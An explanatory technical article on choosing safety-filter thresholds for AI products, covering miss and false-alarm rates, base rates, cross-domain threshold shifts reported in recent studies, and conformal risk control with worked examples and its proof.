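# Calibrating AI safety thresholds to each deployment with statistical guarantees

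## Safety filters, scores and thresholds

A safety filter is a classifier that checks an AI product's inputs and outputs one at a time. Each item may be a user's prompt, the model's answer, or an action an AI agent is about to take, such as sending an email or running a command. The filter gives each item a safety score, which rises with the likelihood that the item breaks the product's policy. The product blocks the item if its score is at or above a threshold, λ, and passes it otherwise.

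The company that makes a filter usually trains it once for all customers. A deployer can often adapt it to a particular application by changing the threshold, without retraining the filter. Choosing the right threshold is difficult, but deployers can use conformal risk control and related statistical methods to pick one from labelled examples of the application, so that a chosen error rate stays within a stated limit.

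### Error rates from a table of counts

Suppose a website runs a filter over 1,000 comments, and people then read all of them and mark each one harmful or harmless under the site's policy. The counts here are invented.

| Safety score | Harmful comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 30 | 5 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 7 | 75 |
| Under 0.2 | 3 | 850 |
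| Total | 50 | 950 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 50 of 1,000 comments, or 5%. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks the top two rows, which hold 40 harmful comments and 25 harmless ones. The other 10 harmful comments get through, so the miss rate, or false negative rate, is 10 of 50, or 20%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless comments that the filter blocks, here 25 of 950, or 2.6%. Precision is the share of blocked comments that are harmful, here 40 of 65, or 62%. The other 38% of blocked comments are harmless, even though the false alarm rate is low, because harmless comments far outnumber harmful ones in the traffic.

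Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cuts the misses to three (6%), but false alarms rise to 100 (10.5%) and precision falls to 32%. Raising it to 0.8 leaves only five false alarms (0.5%) and lifts precision to 86%, but the filter then misses 20 of the 50 harmful comments. Changing λ reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the site would need a better classifier to reduce both. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold. Because 95% of the comments are harmless, a filter that blocked nothing would be 95% accurate. Accuracy also rises from 89.7% at a threshold of 0.2 to 96.5% at 0.5 and 97.5% at 0.8, even though the filter misses 40% of the harmful comments at 0.8.

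Real filters show the same trade-off. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports that raising the threshold of its malicious-speech detector from 0.10 to 0.70 increases the miss rate from 1.55% to 5.56% and cuts the false alarm rate from 0.45% to zero. The paper recommends a threshold of 0.15 or below for uses such as financial transactions and 0.2 for general use.

Off-the-shelf models can differ widely in how they trade false alarms against missed harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had language models judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Each model in effect flagged an item when its probability of answering "flag" exceeded 0.5, so some of the difference may come from where that default threshold falls within each model's range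 of probabilities.

### Three deployments

Which error matters more depends on the application. Take three invented ones.

In a homework helper for children, misses are the most serious errors. Once a child has read a sexual answer or instructions for self-harm, nobody can undo it, whereas a child whose question about the Black Death is wrongly blocked usually only has to reword it.

The publisher of a public comment section under news articles worries about false alarms because each one silences a reader who broke no rule, while moderators can still take down a missed harmful comment after someone reports it. The publisher would watch precision in particular, the share of removed comments that deserved removal, since critics will ask about it.

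False alarms are also a concern for a hospital drug-information assistant, but for a different reason. The nurses and pharmacists who use it routinely ask about fatal doses, opioids and sedatives, and blocking a question about an overdose can delay treatment. Misses still matter, such as failing to block a request for help diverting opioids from the ward. But a question about how much paracetamol is fatal, which counts as harmful for the homework helper, is routine here.

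### How current products present thresholds

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service for text and images. According to its guide, *Moderation*, the service returns an overall true-or-false flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or self-harm. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which raises a flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. For agents, the service also covers tool-call arguments and tool outputs that appear in the conversation.

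The guide tells developers to start with the flag for a first-pass decision and to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model. It doesn't give any cut-offs or a procedure for finding them.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2, 2026) adds a performance figure for each category on text, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The figure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds (recall is the share of harmful items caught, or one minus the miss rate). It is useful for comparing classifiers, but a developer cannot use it to work out the miss rate or the false alarm rate at any one threshold. The document does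 not give either rate or recommend a threshold.

In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked how to choose a threshold after an image was flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. Another user replied that OpenAI doesn't publish the cut-offs for its flags and that they are evidently not 0.5. The guide's sample was not flagged for graphic violence at 0.38, so if the same model version produced both results, the cut-offs must also differ by category. The advice in the thread was to send the service one's own examples of violations and study the scores, which is an informal version of what the statistical methods do.

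Other companies offer named levels instead of letting developers choose any number. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API lets a developer choose, for each category, whether to block content with a high probability of being unsafe, medium and above, or low and above. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google notes that the ratings measure probability, not severity, so "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse harm. Google's cloud platform also scores severity, according to *Safety and content filters*, and its API by default blocks content when either score reaches the chosen level.

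The setting "low" gives the loosest active filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails but the strictest in Microsoft's Foundry service. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "low" is a filter strength that blocks only content the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence. In Foundry, "low" is a severity threshold that flags everything from low severity upward, though Microsoft's documentation confusingly labels it "least restrictive". Microsoft's filters can scan an agent's tool calls and tool responses as well as the user's input and the final output.

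A filter level that suits one deployment can work badly in another. Microsoft classifies a message from someone who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice as low-severity self-harm content. At the strictest setting, a homework helper would therefore block a child's request for help. Microsoft's low-severity examples in the sexual category include medical prescriptions and diagnosis, which could cause problems for the hospital. Microsoft suggests that educational and medical uses may need a custom policy. Its configuration guide advises customers to start with restrictive settings, relax them after confirming acceptable behavior, and measure again after each change. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much to measure or what claims the measurements would support.

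Perspective API, which scores comments for publishers and platforms, will shut down after December 31, 2026, with no direct migration support, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A publisher that blocks comments at a Perspective score of 0.8 cannot simply reuse that threshold with another filter, where it may produce quite different error rates.

### Calibrated scores and chosen thresholds

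People use the word "calibration" both for making scores match probabilities and for setting a threshold, which are different tasks. In the first sense, called probability calibration, 80% of the items that score 0.8 should turn out to be harmful. When OpenAI launched its current moderation model, it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the scores now represent more accurately the probability that content violates its policies. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the second sense, specifying that a "calibrated" guardrail refers to the error rates at a fixed threshold and not the accuracy of the probabilities.

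In the table of comments, only ten of the thirty comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 were harmful, so these scores are far too high as probabilities. The site can still rely on the 20% miss rate at a threshold of 0.5, because that rate comes from counting labelled comments and doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the site could also estimate the miss rate from unlabelled comments, by dividing the sum of the scores below the threshold by the sum of all the scores. But this works only while the scores stay calibrated on the site's own traffic, and checking that requires labels.

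Researchers usually measure probability calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A classifier can sort items well and still have a high calibration error. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.0875 for its own filter and 0.1384 for the competing Qwen3Guard, and describes existing filters as overconfident.

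A common way to correct miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds behind each score by a single constant fitted on labelled data. In Hu's tests it cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changed none of their verdicts, because dividing by a positive constant keeps every score on the same side of 0.5. Thresholds other than 0.5 need adjusting. With a constant of 2.7, the value that fitted OLMo-2-7B best, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.69, so a product that blocks at 0.8 would start to pass that item unless its operator lowered the threshold to 0.63. With the lower threshold, the filter blocks exactly what it blocked before, because scaling keeps the items in the same order. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it missed more harmful content than any of the others.

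### What a guarantee promises

If the site picks a threshold of 0.2 from its table, its measured miss rate is 6%, based on three misses among 50 harmful comments. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 17%, and even this doesn't account for the site having picked the threshold after looking at the counts. Statistical guarantees are a way to deal with this uncertainty.

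Calibration methods start from a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that the filter's makers did not use in training. Because the examples are new to the filter, they can be used to estimate how it performs on new material. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses about 500 labelled images in its opening example. The deployer then defines a loss, a number for how bad one decision is. For misses, the loss is 1 when a harmful item passes and 0 when the filter blocks it. The risk is the average loss over the deployment's traffic. Here the average covers only harmful items, so the risk is the miss rate. The largest risk the deployer will accept is the risk budget, α. A deployer who will accept 5% of harmful items getting through sets α at 0.05.

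The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and future examples together would not change their joint distribution. Independent random samples from the same stable traffic satisfy this assumption. A log of previously blocked items violates it and makes the filter look safer than it is. The filter caught every harmful item in the log, so the miss rate at the old threshold appears to be zero.

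Guarantees differ in how they account for an unrepresentative calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) bounds the expected loss on the next example by α, averaged over possible calibration sets as well as possible next examples. The risk of one particular deployment may therefore be above α while the risk of others is below it. A high-confidence guarantee adds a failure probability, δ. If many deployers each drew their own calibration set and followed the same procedure with δ at 5%, at most about 5% of them would get a threshold whose true risk exceeds α.

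Neither kind requires good scores. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain for the closely related case of prediction sets, the guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise, but the result is useless. A filter with random scores would have to block about 95% of all items, including harmless ones, to keep its miss rate to 5%.

Under a statistical guarantee, the chosen error rate stays within the risk budget, either on average over possible calibration sets or except with a stated failure probability. The guarantee applies to the traffic that the calibration set represents, taken as a whole. For the homework helper, that is the mix of messages its operator sampled. The guarantee does not extend to another product's users or to any one child.

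## Why one threshold gives different error rates in different applications

The homework helper, the comment section and the hospital assistant can run the same filter at the same threshold and still have different error rates, for three reasons. First, their policies differ. The question about a fatal dose of paracetamol may get the same score in all three, but blocking it is a false alarm only in the hospital. Second, their base rates differ, meaning that harmful items are more common in some applications than in others. Third, scores can run higher in one application than in another. A filter trained on general chat may well score nurses' harmless questions, which are full of drug names and doses, above a child's harmless questions about the Tudors.

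These causes are worth separating because they affect different measurements. The miss rate is calculated only from harmful items and the false alarm rate only from harmless ones, so a change in the base rate alone changes neither. It does change precision, which depends on how many items of each kind there are. A change in policy or in the scores can alter all three.

### How the base rate changes precision

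The table shows the results of filtering 10,000 messages at four base rates of harmful messages, using a filter that misses 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

| Base rate | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |

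When 10% of the traffic is harmful, 83% of the blocked messages deserve it. When 0.1% is, only 9 of the 209 do, although the filter's miss rate and false alarm rate are exactly the same. With π for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate,

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

To keep 83% precision at a base rate of 0.1% without missing more harmful messages, the filter would have to cut its false alarm rate by a factor of about 110, to about 0.018% of harmless messages.

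A lower base rate also reduces the share of harmful requests among those the filter passes, from about 1.1% at a base rate of 10% to about 0.01% at 0.1%. A hospital where almost nobody asks for anything improper could therefore report that very few harmful requests get through, even though nearly every request it blocks comes from a nurse or pharmacist doing their job.

A filter's precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to its precision in a deployment with a different base rate. Harmful items make up 7% of ToxicChat and 68% of Aegis 1.0, two of the benchmarks in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). The filter in the example would have a precision of 78% on ToxicChat and 99% on Aegis 1.0. A publisher that wants most of its removals to be justified has to know the base rate in its own comments. The homework helper's operator can set a limit on the miss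 rate without knowing the base rate, but someone still has to find enough harmful messages to measure the miss rate.

The base rate also affects probability calibration. Suppose that in an application where 10% of traffic is harmful, half of the items that score 0.5 are harmful, so the score is accurate as a probability. In an application where only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, but harmful and harmless items each look the same as in the first, an item with that score has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, by Bayes' rule.

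### Policies that disagree about what is harmful

Some differences in policy reflect real disagreement about what is toxic, so better labelling would not remove them. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. Two publishers could therefore carefully label the same comments according to their own readers' views and measure different miss rates for the same filter at the same threshold.

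In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well moving the threshold works when policies differ only in strictness. Their benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 model responses from public English-language moderation data. Each item has one of five severity levels: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A language model proposed the labels, and human annotators checked and corrected them. The model and the humans agreed on only 70% of prompts and 63% of responses, so the boundaries between levels are not obvious.

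The benchmark then applies three policies to the same items. The strict policy allows only benign content, the moderate policy also allows low-severity content, and the loose policy bans only high- and extreme-severity content. Ding and colleagues used 400 held-out items to choose a separate threshold for each filter under each policy, and measured the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is high only when a filter catches most harmful items and most of what it blocks is harmful. The table gives F1 on prompts, out of 100, with the tuned thresholds. The last row gives the score of a filter that flags every prompt.

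| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 score is 16 points lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, a relative fall of 19.2%. The change in base rate probably accounts for much of this fall, though Ding and colleagues attribute it to the filter's brittleness. Half the prompts are harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter are under the loose one, and F1 falls with the base rate because precision does. A filter that missed 15% of harmful prompts and flagged 20% of harmless ones under both policies would score 83 under the strict policy and 69 under the loose one.

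Comparing filters under the same policy avoids this problem. Qwen3Guard and FlexGuard, the authors' own filter, are one point apart under the strict policy and 11 points apart under the loose one, on identical prompts with identical labels. The results for model responses also show that the base rate doesn't fully explain the differences. On those responses, Qwen3Guard's F1 is lowest under the strict policy, at 69 compared with 81 under the moderate one, although the strict policy has the highest base rate.

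The remaining problem is that a filter may rank items in the wrong order for a site's policy. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because it only moves the point where the ranking is split. Like the Gemini API's ratings, the scores of a filter trained on safe and unsafe labels reflect the probability that content is unsafe, not its severity. Suppose such a filter gives a crude but mild insult a score of 0.95, because it plainly breaks the training policy, and gives a veiled threat of violence 0.7. A site that bans both can set its threshold at 0.5, but no threshold works for a site that allows insults and bans threats, because any value low enough to block the threat also blocks the insult.

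FlexGuard tries to make the order of its scores match the severity of the content. Its training data had only safe and unsafe labels, so Ding and colleagues had a language model score each example from 0 to 100 using a written rubric that gave each severity level a 20-point range. They adjusted the scores to agree with the original labels, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce them, and then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the target. A deployer can block at 20, 40 or 60, depending on the policy, or tune the threshold on labelled examples. On prompts, the fixed thresholds gave F1 scores of 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6, not far below those from tuned thresholds.

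An ablation supports this explanation. The same base model trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64 on prompts across the three policies, compared with 82 for the full FlexGuard. Training it to give graded scores derived only from those binary labels gave an average of 65, while training it on the rubric scores gave 78 before any reinforcement learning. So the gain came from the severity information, not merely from a finer scale. However, FlexGuard has an advantage on FlexBench because its training scores and the benchmark's labels are based on the same rubric.

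Tuning alone can also make performance worse. On responses under the moderate policy, WildGuard scored 77.5 at its default threshold but 54.5 after tuning, the same score it would have received by flagging everything.

Even a perfect severity score would help only when policies rank harms in the same order but set different thresholds. The hospital's policy differs from the homework helper's in more than strictness. It allows a detailed question about lethal doses but forbids a politely worded request for help hiding missing opioids, which might well score lower on a general severity scale.

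An August 2026 audit by Sadhu and colleagues found that filters given a written policy often fail to apply its rules. Each test case paired a rule with a scenario, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data and an account of how long it kept the data. Their own detector separated violations from compliant cases just as well when they deleted the rule or replaced it with one from another field. Latent Policy Guard, a filter designed to read a custom policy, cited the right clause more than 90% of the time. Yet when they swapped the violated clause for one that permitted the conduct, its verdict changed in only 7% of cases.

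Sadhu and colleagues also built sets of four cases by crossing two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone determines the answer. Latent Policy Guard got all four cases right in 1% of the sets. A general language model got no sets fully right when it had to answer immediately, but got about 74% of a sample of 40 sets right when it could reason step by step. A filter that reasons this way could follow a local policy much better, but it would need more time and computation for every message.

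### Thresholds moved without correction

The same filter score can mean different things on different data. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability calibration of nine filters on 12 public datasets. Most of the filters were overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The calibration error of the original Llama Guard ranged from 9% on OpenAI's moderation data to 68% on harmful prompts from HarmBench. The error also depended on which chatbot had written the text. Llama Guard 2 had an error of 6% on answers from Qwen and 39% on answers from Zephyr, which suggests that an operator who changes the chatbot should check the filter again.

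Those filters are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public filters on three benchmarks of agent behavior and custom policies, and every filter had a calibration error above 30% on at least one benchmark.

However, calibration error doesn't directly measure whether a threshold carries over from one application to another. If a filter were overconfident in the same way everywhere, a threshold would carry over well. Several studies from 2026 test thresholds by choosing one on one set of data, applying it unchanged to another, and counting the errors.

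The largest such test, in the audit by Sadhu and colleagues, covers 20 regulatory domains, including European data protection, American health privacy and Google's platform policies. It uses a simple detector that reads the internal activations of a small language model. The detector averages the activations for compliant texts and for violating texts, then scores a new text by where its activation falls along the line between the two averages.

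Sadhu and colleagues measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant case. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. They fitted the detector on each domain and tested it on every other domain, which gives 380 ordered pairs. Average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, and no pair scored below 0.79.

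The thresholds did much worse. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, which many deployers could accept. But the 95th percentile across domain pairs was 26% to 31%, so about one pair in twenty had a false alarm rate at least five times the intended one. Some of the spread is noise, because the test sets had at most 100 compliant cases each and only 16 in the smallest domain. With 100 cases, though, chance alone would seldom push the measured rate above 10% if the true rate were 5%.

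AUROC can stay high when a fixed threshold fails, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every text in a new domain scores 0.1 higher, the order stays the same, but more harmless texts end up above the threshold. Average accuracy can also obscure large drops in individual cases. With a threshold midway between the two class averages, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% on average, but to 56% in the worst cases. Random guessing would score 50%, since half the texts are violations.

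This detector is a research tool, but commercial-style filters in the same study had a related problem. Their default thresholds suit ordinary harmful content, and they rarely flag regulatory violations. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, yet caught only 8% of violations at its default threshold. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled pairs in each domain raised its F1 from 16 to 77. The same method raised the F1 of the smallest Llama Guard 3, which had an AUROC of 0.749, from 27 to only 54, below the 67 that flagging everything would have scored. A local threshold therefore does little unless the filter already ranks local items well.

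Safety filters for images show similar shifts. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models whether content was safe, and used the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score. They chose thresholds for 5% false alarms on about 8,100 training images from a benchmark called UnsafeBench. On new images from the same benchmark, the false alarm rate averaged 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on how they formed the score. On HoliSafe-Bench, where the models judged an image and a text query together, the rate averaged 16.2% to 17.4%.

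The models also caught more of the unsafe material on HoliSafe-Bench. With one version of the score, they caught about 41%, compared with 30% on the other benchmark. Scores near the threshold had evidently shifted upward for both safe and unsafe inputs. The two benchmarks have similar base rates, 38% and 43%, and that difference wouldn't affect the false alarm rate. But the benchmarks test different things, so a change of policy may account for part of the increase.

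Weng and colleagues then repeated the test with scores calibrated as probabilities on UnsafeBench. The false alarm rate on HoliSafe-Bench was no better, at 17.4% for one method and 19.5% for the other. This result adds to the 2024 work on calibration by showing that improving the probabilities on one dataset need not preserve an error rate on another.

The study also found that when a general model is used as a filter, its scores depend on how the instruction is worded. Across 15 rewordings that left the task unchanged, the score of a typical input had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. An operator who edits the filter's prompt should therefore expect the old threshold to give different error rates, even on the same traffic.

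In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) studied a guardrail that scores an email agent's reply by its textual overlap with the records the agent has retrieved. Two language models wrote the replies, and each had its own threshold, set on 192 legitimate replies so that at most three would raise an alarm. None did. Xiao then tested the thresholds on 192 further legitimate replies per model. The kinds of task were the same, including quotation and the reuse of templates, but the wording of the requests and the format of the records were new. One model's replies now raised 15 false alarms (7.8%) and the other's raised 69 (35.9%). Policy and base rate cannot explain the change, because the test of false alarms used only legitimate replies.

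The absence of false alarms on the 192 calibration replies is weaker evidence than that number suggests, because the replies came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies to each. If replies to the same template tend to pass or fail together, seeing no alarms across 24 templates is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 12%. An unlucky choice of templates might therefore explain the 7.8%, but is unlikely to explain the 35.9%. In an earlier experiment by Xiao, where the calibration and test replies shared their templates, the calibrated thresholds raised no false alarms in the test.

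Thresholds on confidence have the same weakness as thresholds on harm. Some products let the filter decide only when it is confident, and refer everything else to a person or a stronger model. The automated share is the fraction of cases the filter decides alone. Pham and colleagues examined this with a small filter trained on 1,000 safety cases, most of them rewritten in several forms, such as a single prompt, a conversation or the log of an AI agent's actions. They used held-out cases to set a confidence threshold so that the automated share would be at least 80%.

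On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, the automated share fell to 34%, 42% and 41% for a version of the filter trained without one penalty. The penalty is for confidence that doesn't match how reliably the model judges the same case in its other forms. A team expecting at most 2,000 referrals from every 10,000 items would have received about 6,600 in the worst case. With the penalty, the automated share was 73% to 78%, but the filter's own decisions were less accurate on average, partly because it referred fewer of the hard cases. Its F1 on the agent logs was 75 instead of 88.

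## Setting a threshold so that the average error stays within a budget

A threshold tuned elsewhere can produce several times the intended error rate, so a deployer needs to set it on examples from its own application. Conformal risk control (CRC) is a simple way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it from conformal prediction, a method for putting error bounds on a model's predictions that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators introduced in the late 1990s. CRC works with any filter because it uses only the calibration examples' scores and labels.

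### The rule

For a budget on misses, CRC has four steps.

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as the threshold rises. Misses qualify, since raising the threshold can turn a block into a miss but not the reverse.
2. At each candidate threshold, add up the losses on the n calibration examples.
3. Add 1, the largest loss the next example could have, and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the result is at most α. If there is none, block everything.

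With Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on the i-th example at threshold λ, the chosen threshold is

λ̂ = the largest λ for which [L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The highest qualifying threshold is the least restrictive, so it blocks as few harmless items as the budget permits. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the rule for a parameter whose higher values make the system more cautious, so they choose the smallest qualifying value instead.

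Suppose the operator of the homework helper has 999 harmful messages, sampled from its own traffic and labelled by people, and will accept a 5% miss rate. The rule requires (misses + 1) / 1,000 to be at most 0.05, so the filter may miss at most 49 of the 999. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, assuming no ties, sets the threshold λ at the 50th lowest. The filter blocks anything at or above the threshold, so it misses only the 49 messages below it. If the 50th lowest score is 0.12, then λ is 0.12. This calculation doesn't require any harmless messages.

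The extra 1 in the formula matters most when examples are scarce. With 20 harmful messages and a 5% budget for misses, CRC allows no misses among the 20. It sets the threshold at the lowest score, and the next harmful message has a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of scoring below it. Without the extra 1, the rule would allow one miss and set the threshold at the second-lowest score, which raises the chance to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the budget. With fewer than 19 harmful examples, no threshold qualifies for a 5% budget, so CRC blocks everything.

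Tied scores make the rule stricter than necessary. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that language models asked to score emails used only 10 or 11 distinct values. If 30 of the homework helper's 999 harmful messages scored 0.1 and another 40 scored 0.2, CRC would set the threshold at 0.2 and miss 30, because any higher threshold would miss at least 70. The guarantee would still hold, but more than a third of the budget would go unused.

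### Why the bound holds

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares λ̂ with a threshold that nobody can compute in practice, because it depends on the next example too. Let λ* be the largest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + Lₙ₊₁(λ)] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lₙ₊₁ is the loss on the next example.

The condition for λ̂ is the same as the condition for λ*, except that it has a 1 in place of Lₙ₊₁(λ). Since no loss exceeds 1, every threshold that satisfies the condition for λ̂ also satisfies the one for λ*. So λ̂ is never higher than λ*.

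Because the loss never falls as the threshold rises, the next example's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ*.

Now consider the n + 1 examples as an unordered group. The value of λ* depends on which examples are in the group but not on their order. Under exchangeability, each member of the group is equally likely to be the one that came last. Given the group, the expected loss of the next example at λ* is therefore the plain average of all n + 1 losses at λ*, and this average is at most α by the definition of λ*. The same is true of every possible group, so

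E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ*)] ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, the filter blocks everything and the loss is zero.

The argument has to go through λ* because λ̂ depends on the calibration examples but not on the next example. The operator picked λ̂ to keep the calibration losses low, so those losses slightly understate the expected loss on the next example. In the homework helper, the miss rate on the calibration set is 49 of 999, or 4.9%, while the expected miss rate on the next harmful message is 5%. The expected rate is 5% because the next message is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and it gets through only if it lands in the lowest 50.

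CRC meets its bound without setting a very cautious threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent examples with untied scores, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). If the loss is always 0 or 1, conformal prediction's tighter lower bound of α − 1/(n + 1) applies.

The proof fails if the loss can either rise or fall as the threshold rises. This matters to the publisher of the comment section, who cares about precision. Raising the threshold usually reduces the share of removed comments that are harmless, but that share can rise if, for example, the highest-scoring comments come from readers quoting a slur to condemn it. For losses like this, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the rule's expected loss comes as close to 1 as they like, whatever the value of α. They also offer a repair, which assigns each example the largest loss it would have at the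 chosen threshold or any more restrictive one. This restores the guarantee but makes the filter much too restrictive unless the original loss nearly always moves in one direction.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the one-direction requirement with a measure of stability. A rule is stable if leaving an example out of the calibration set raises the loss on that example only a little. CRC is perfectly stable when the loss is one-directional, and a less stable rule can exceed its budget by at most the amount of its instability. Angelopoulos proves that this excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the shape of the loss, if the examples are independent, the grid of thresholds is fixed and the strictest setting has no loss. A publisher with enough labelled comments could therefore still limit a loss based on precision, with some allowance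 for the excess.

### The spread around the average

The homework helper's 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, but its operator has only one. Once the operator fixes the threshold, the true miss rate is the share of all harmful traffic that scores below it.

For independent examples without ties, the distribution of the true miss rate is known exactly. If each harmful message's score is replaced by its percentile among all harmful traffic, the percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true miss rate is the 50th lowest of 999 such percentiles, so it follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the equivalent result for conformal prediction.

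This distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets give a true miss rate between 3.9% and 6.2%. About 48% of operators who follow the procedure correctly would still exceed their 5% budget. Most of them would exceed it only slightly, and about 1 in 250 of all operators would have a miss rate above 7%. The spread is wider with less data. With 99 harmful examples, the distribution is Beta(5, 95), which has the same mean, but its middle 90% runs from about 2% to 9%.

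*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while its tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the mean equals the budget exactly only when α(n + 1) is a whole number. For the homework helper, α(n + 1) is 50, so the two are equal. With 1,009 examples it would be 50.5, but the rule would still allow only 49 misses, so the expected miss rate would be 4.95%.

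Angelopoulos and colleagues observed a similar spread when they used CRC to limit the share of each polyp's pixels that a medical image model misses. They set a budget of 10% and repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time calibrating on 1,000 randomly chosen images and testing on the other 781. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images.

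An average guarantee may suit a company that calibrates hundreds of filters and cares about their combined performance. The homework helper's operator has one product and one threshold, so they might prefer a high-confidence guarantee, even though it requires a more restrictive threshold.

### Misses among harmful items or among all traffic

A 5% budget on misses can apply to the average loss over harmful messages only, as in the homework helper, or over all messages, with each harmless message given a loss of zero. CRC works equally well for either loss, but the second average can be small merely because harm is rare. It equals π × m, where π is the base rate of harmful messages and m is the miss rate among them.

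The table shows both measures for a poor filter that misses 40% of harmful messages.

| Base rate | Misses as a share of harmful messages | Misses as a share of all messages | The same share with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

The poor filter meets a 5% budget on all messages at every base rate in the table. Having no filter also meets it at base rates of 1% and 0.1%. To match a 5% miss rate at a base rate of 1%, the operator would have to set the budget on all messages at 0.05%.

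The all-traffic loss is useful to the publisher's moderators, who want to know how many harmful comments will slip through per 10,000 because they have to remove them by hand. It also lets the publisher calibrate on a plain random sample of comments without first collecting a large set of harmful ones. But unlike the miss rate, it changes with the base rate. If a political scandal doubles the share of harmful comments, the all-traffic loss doubles.

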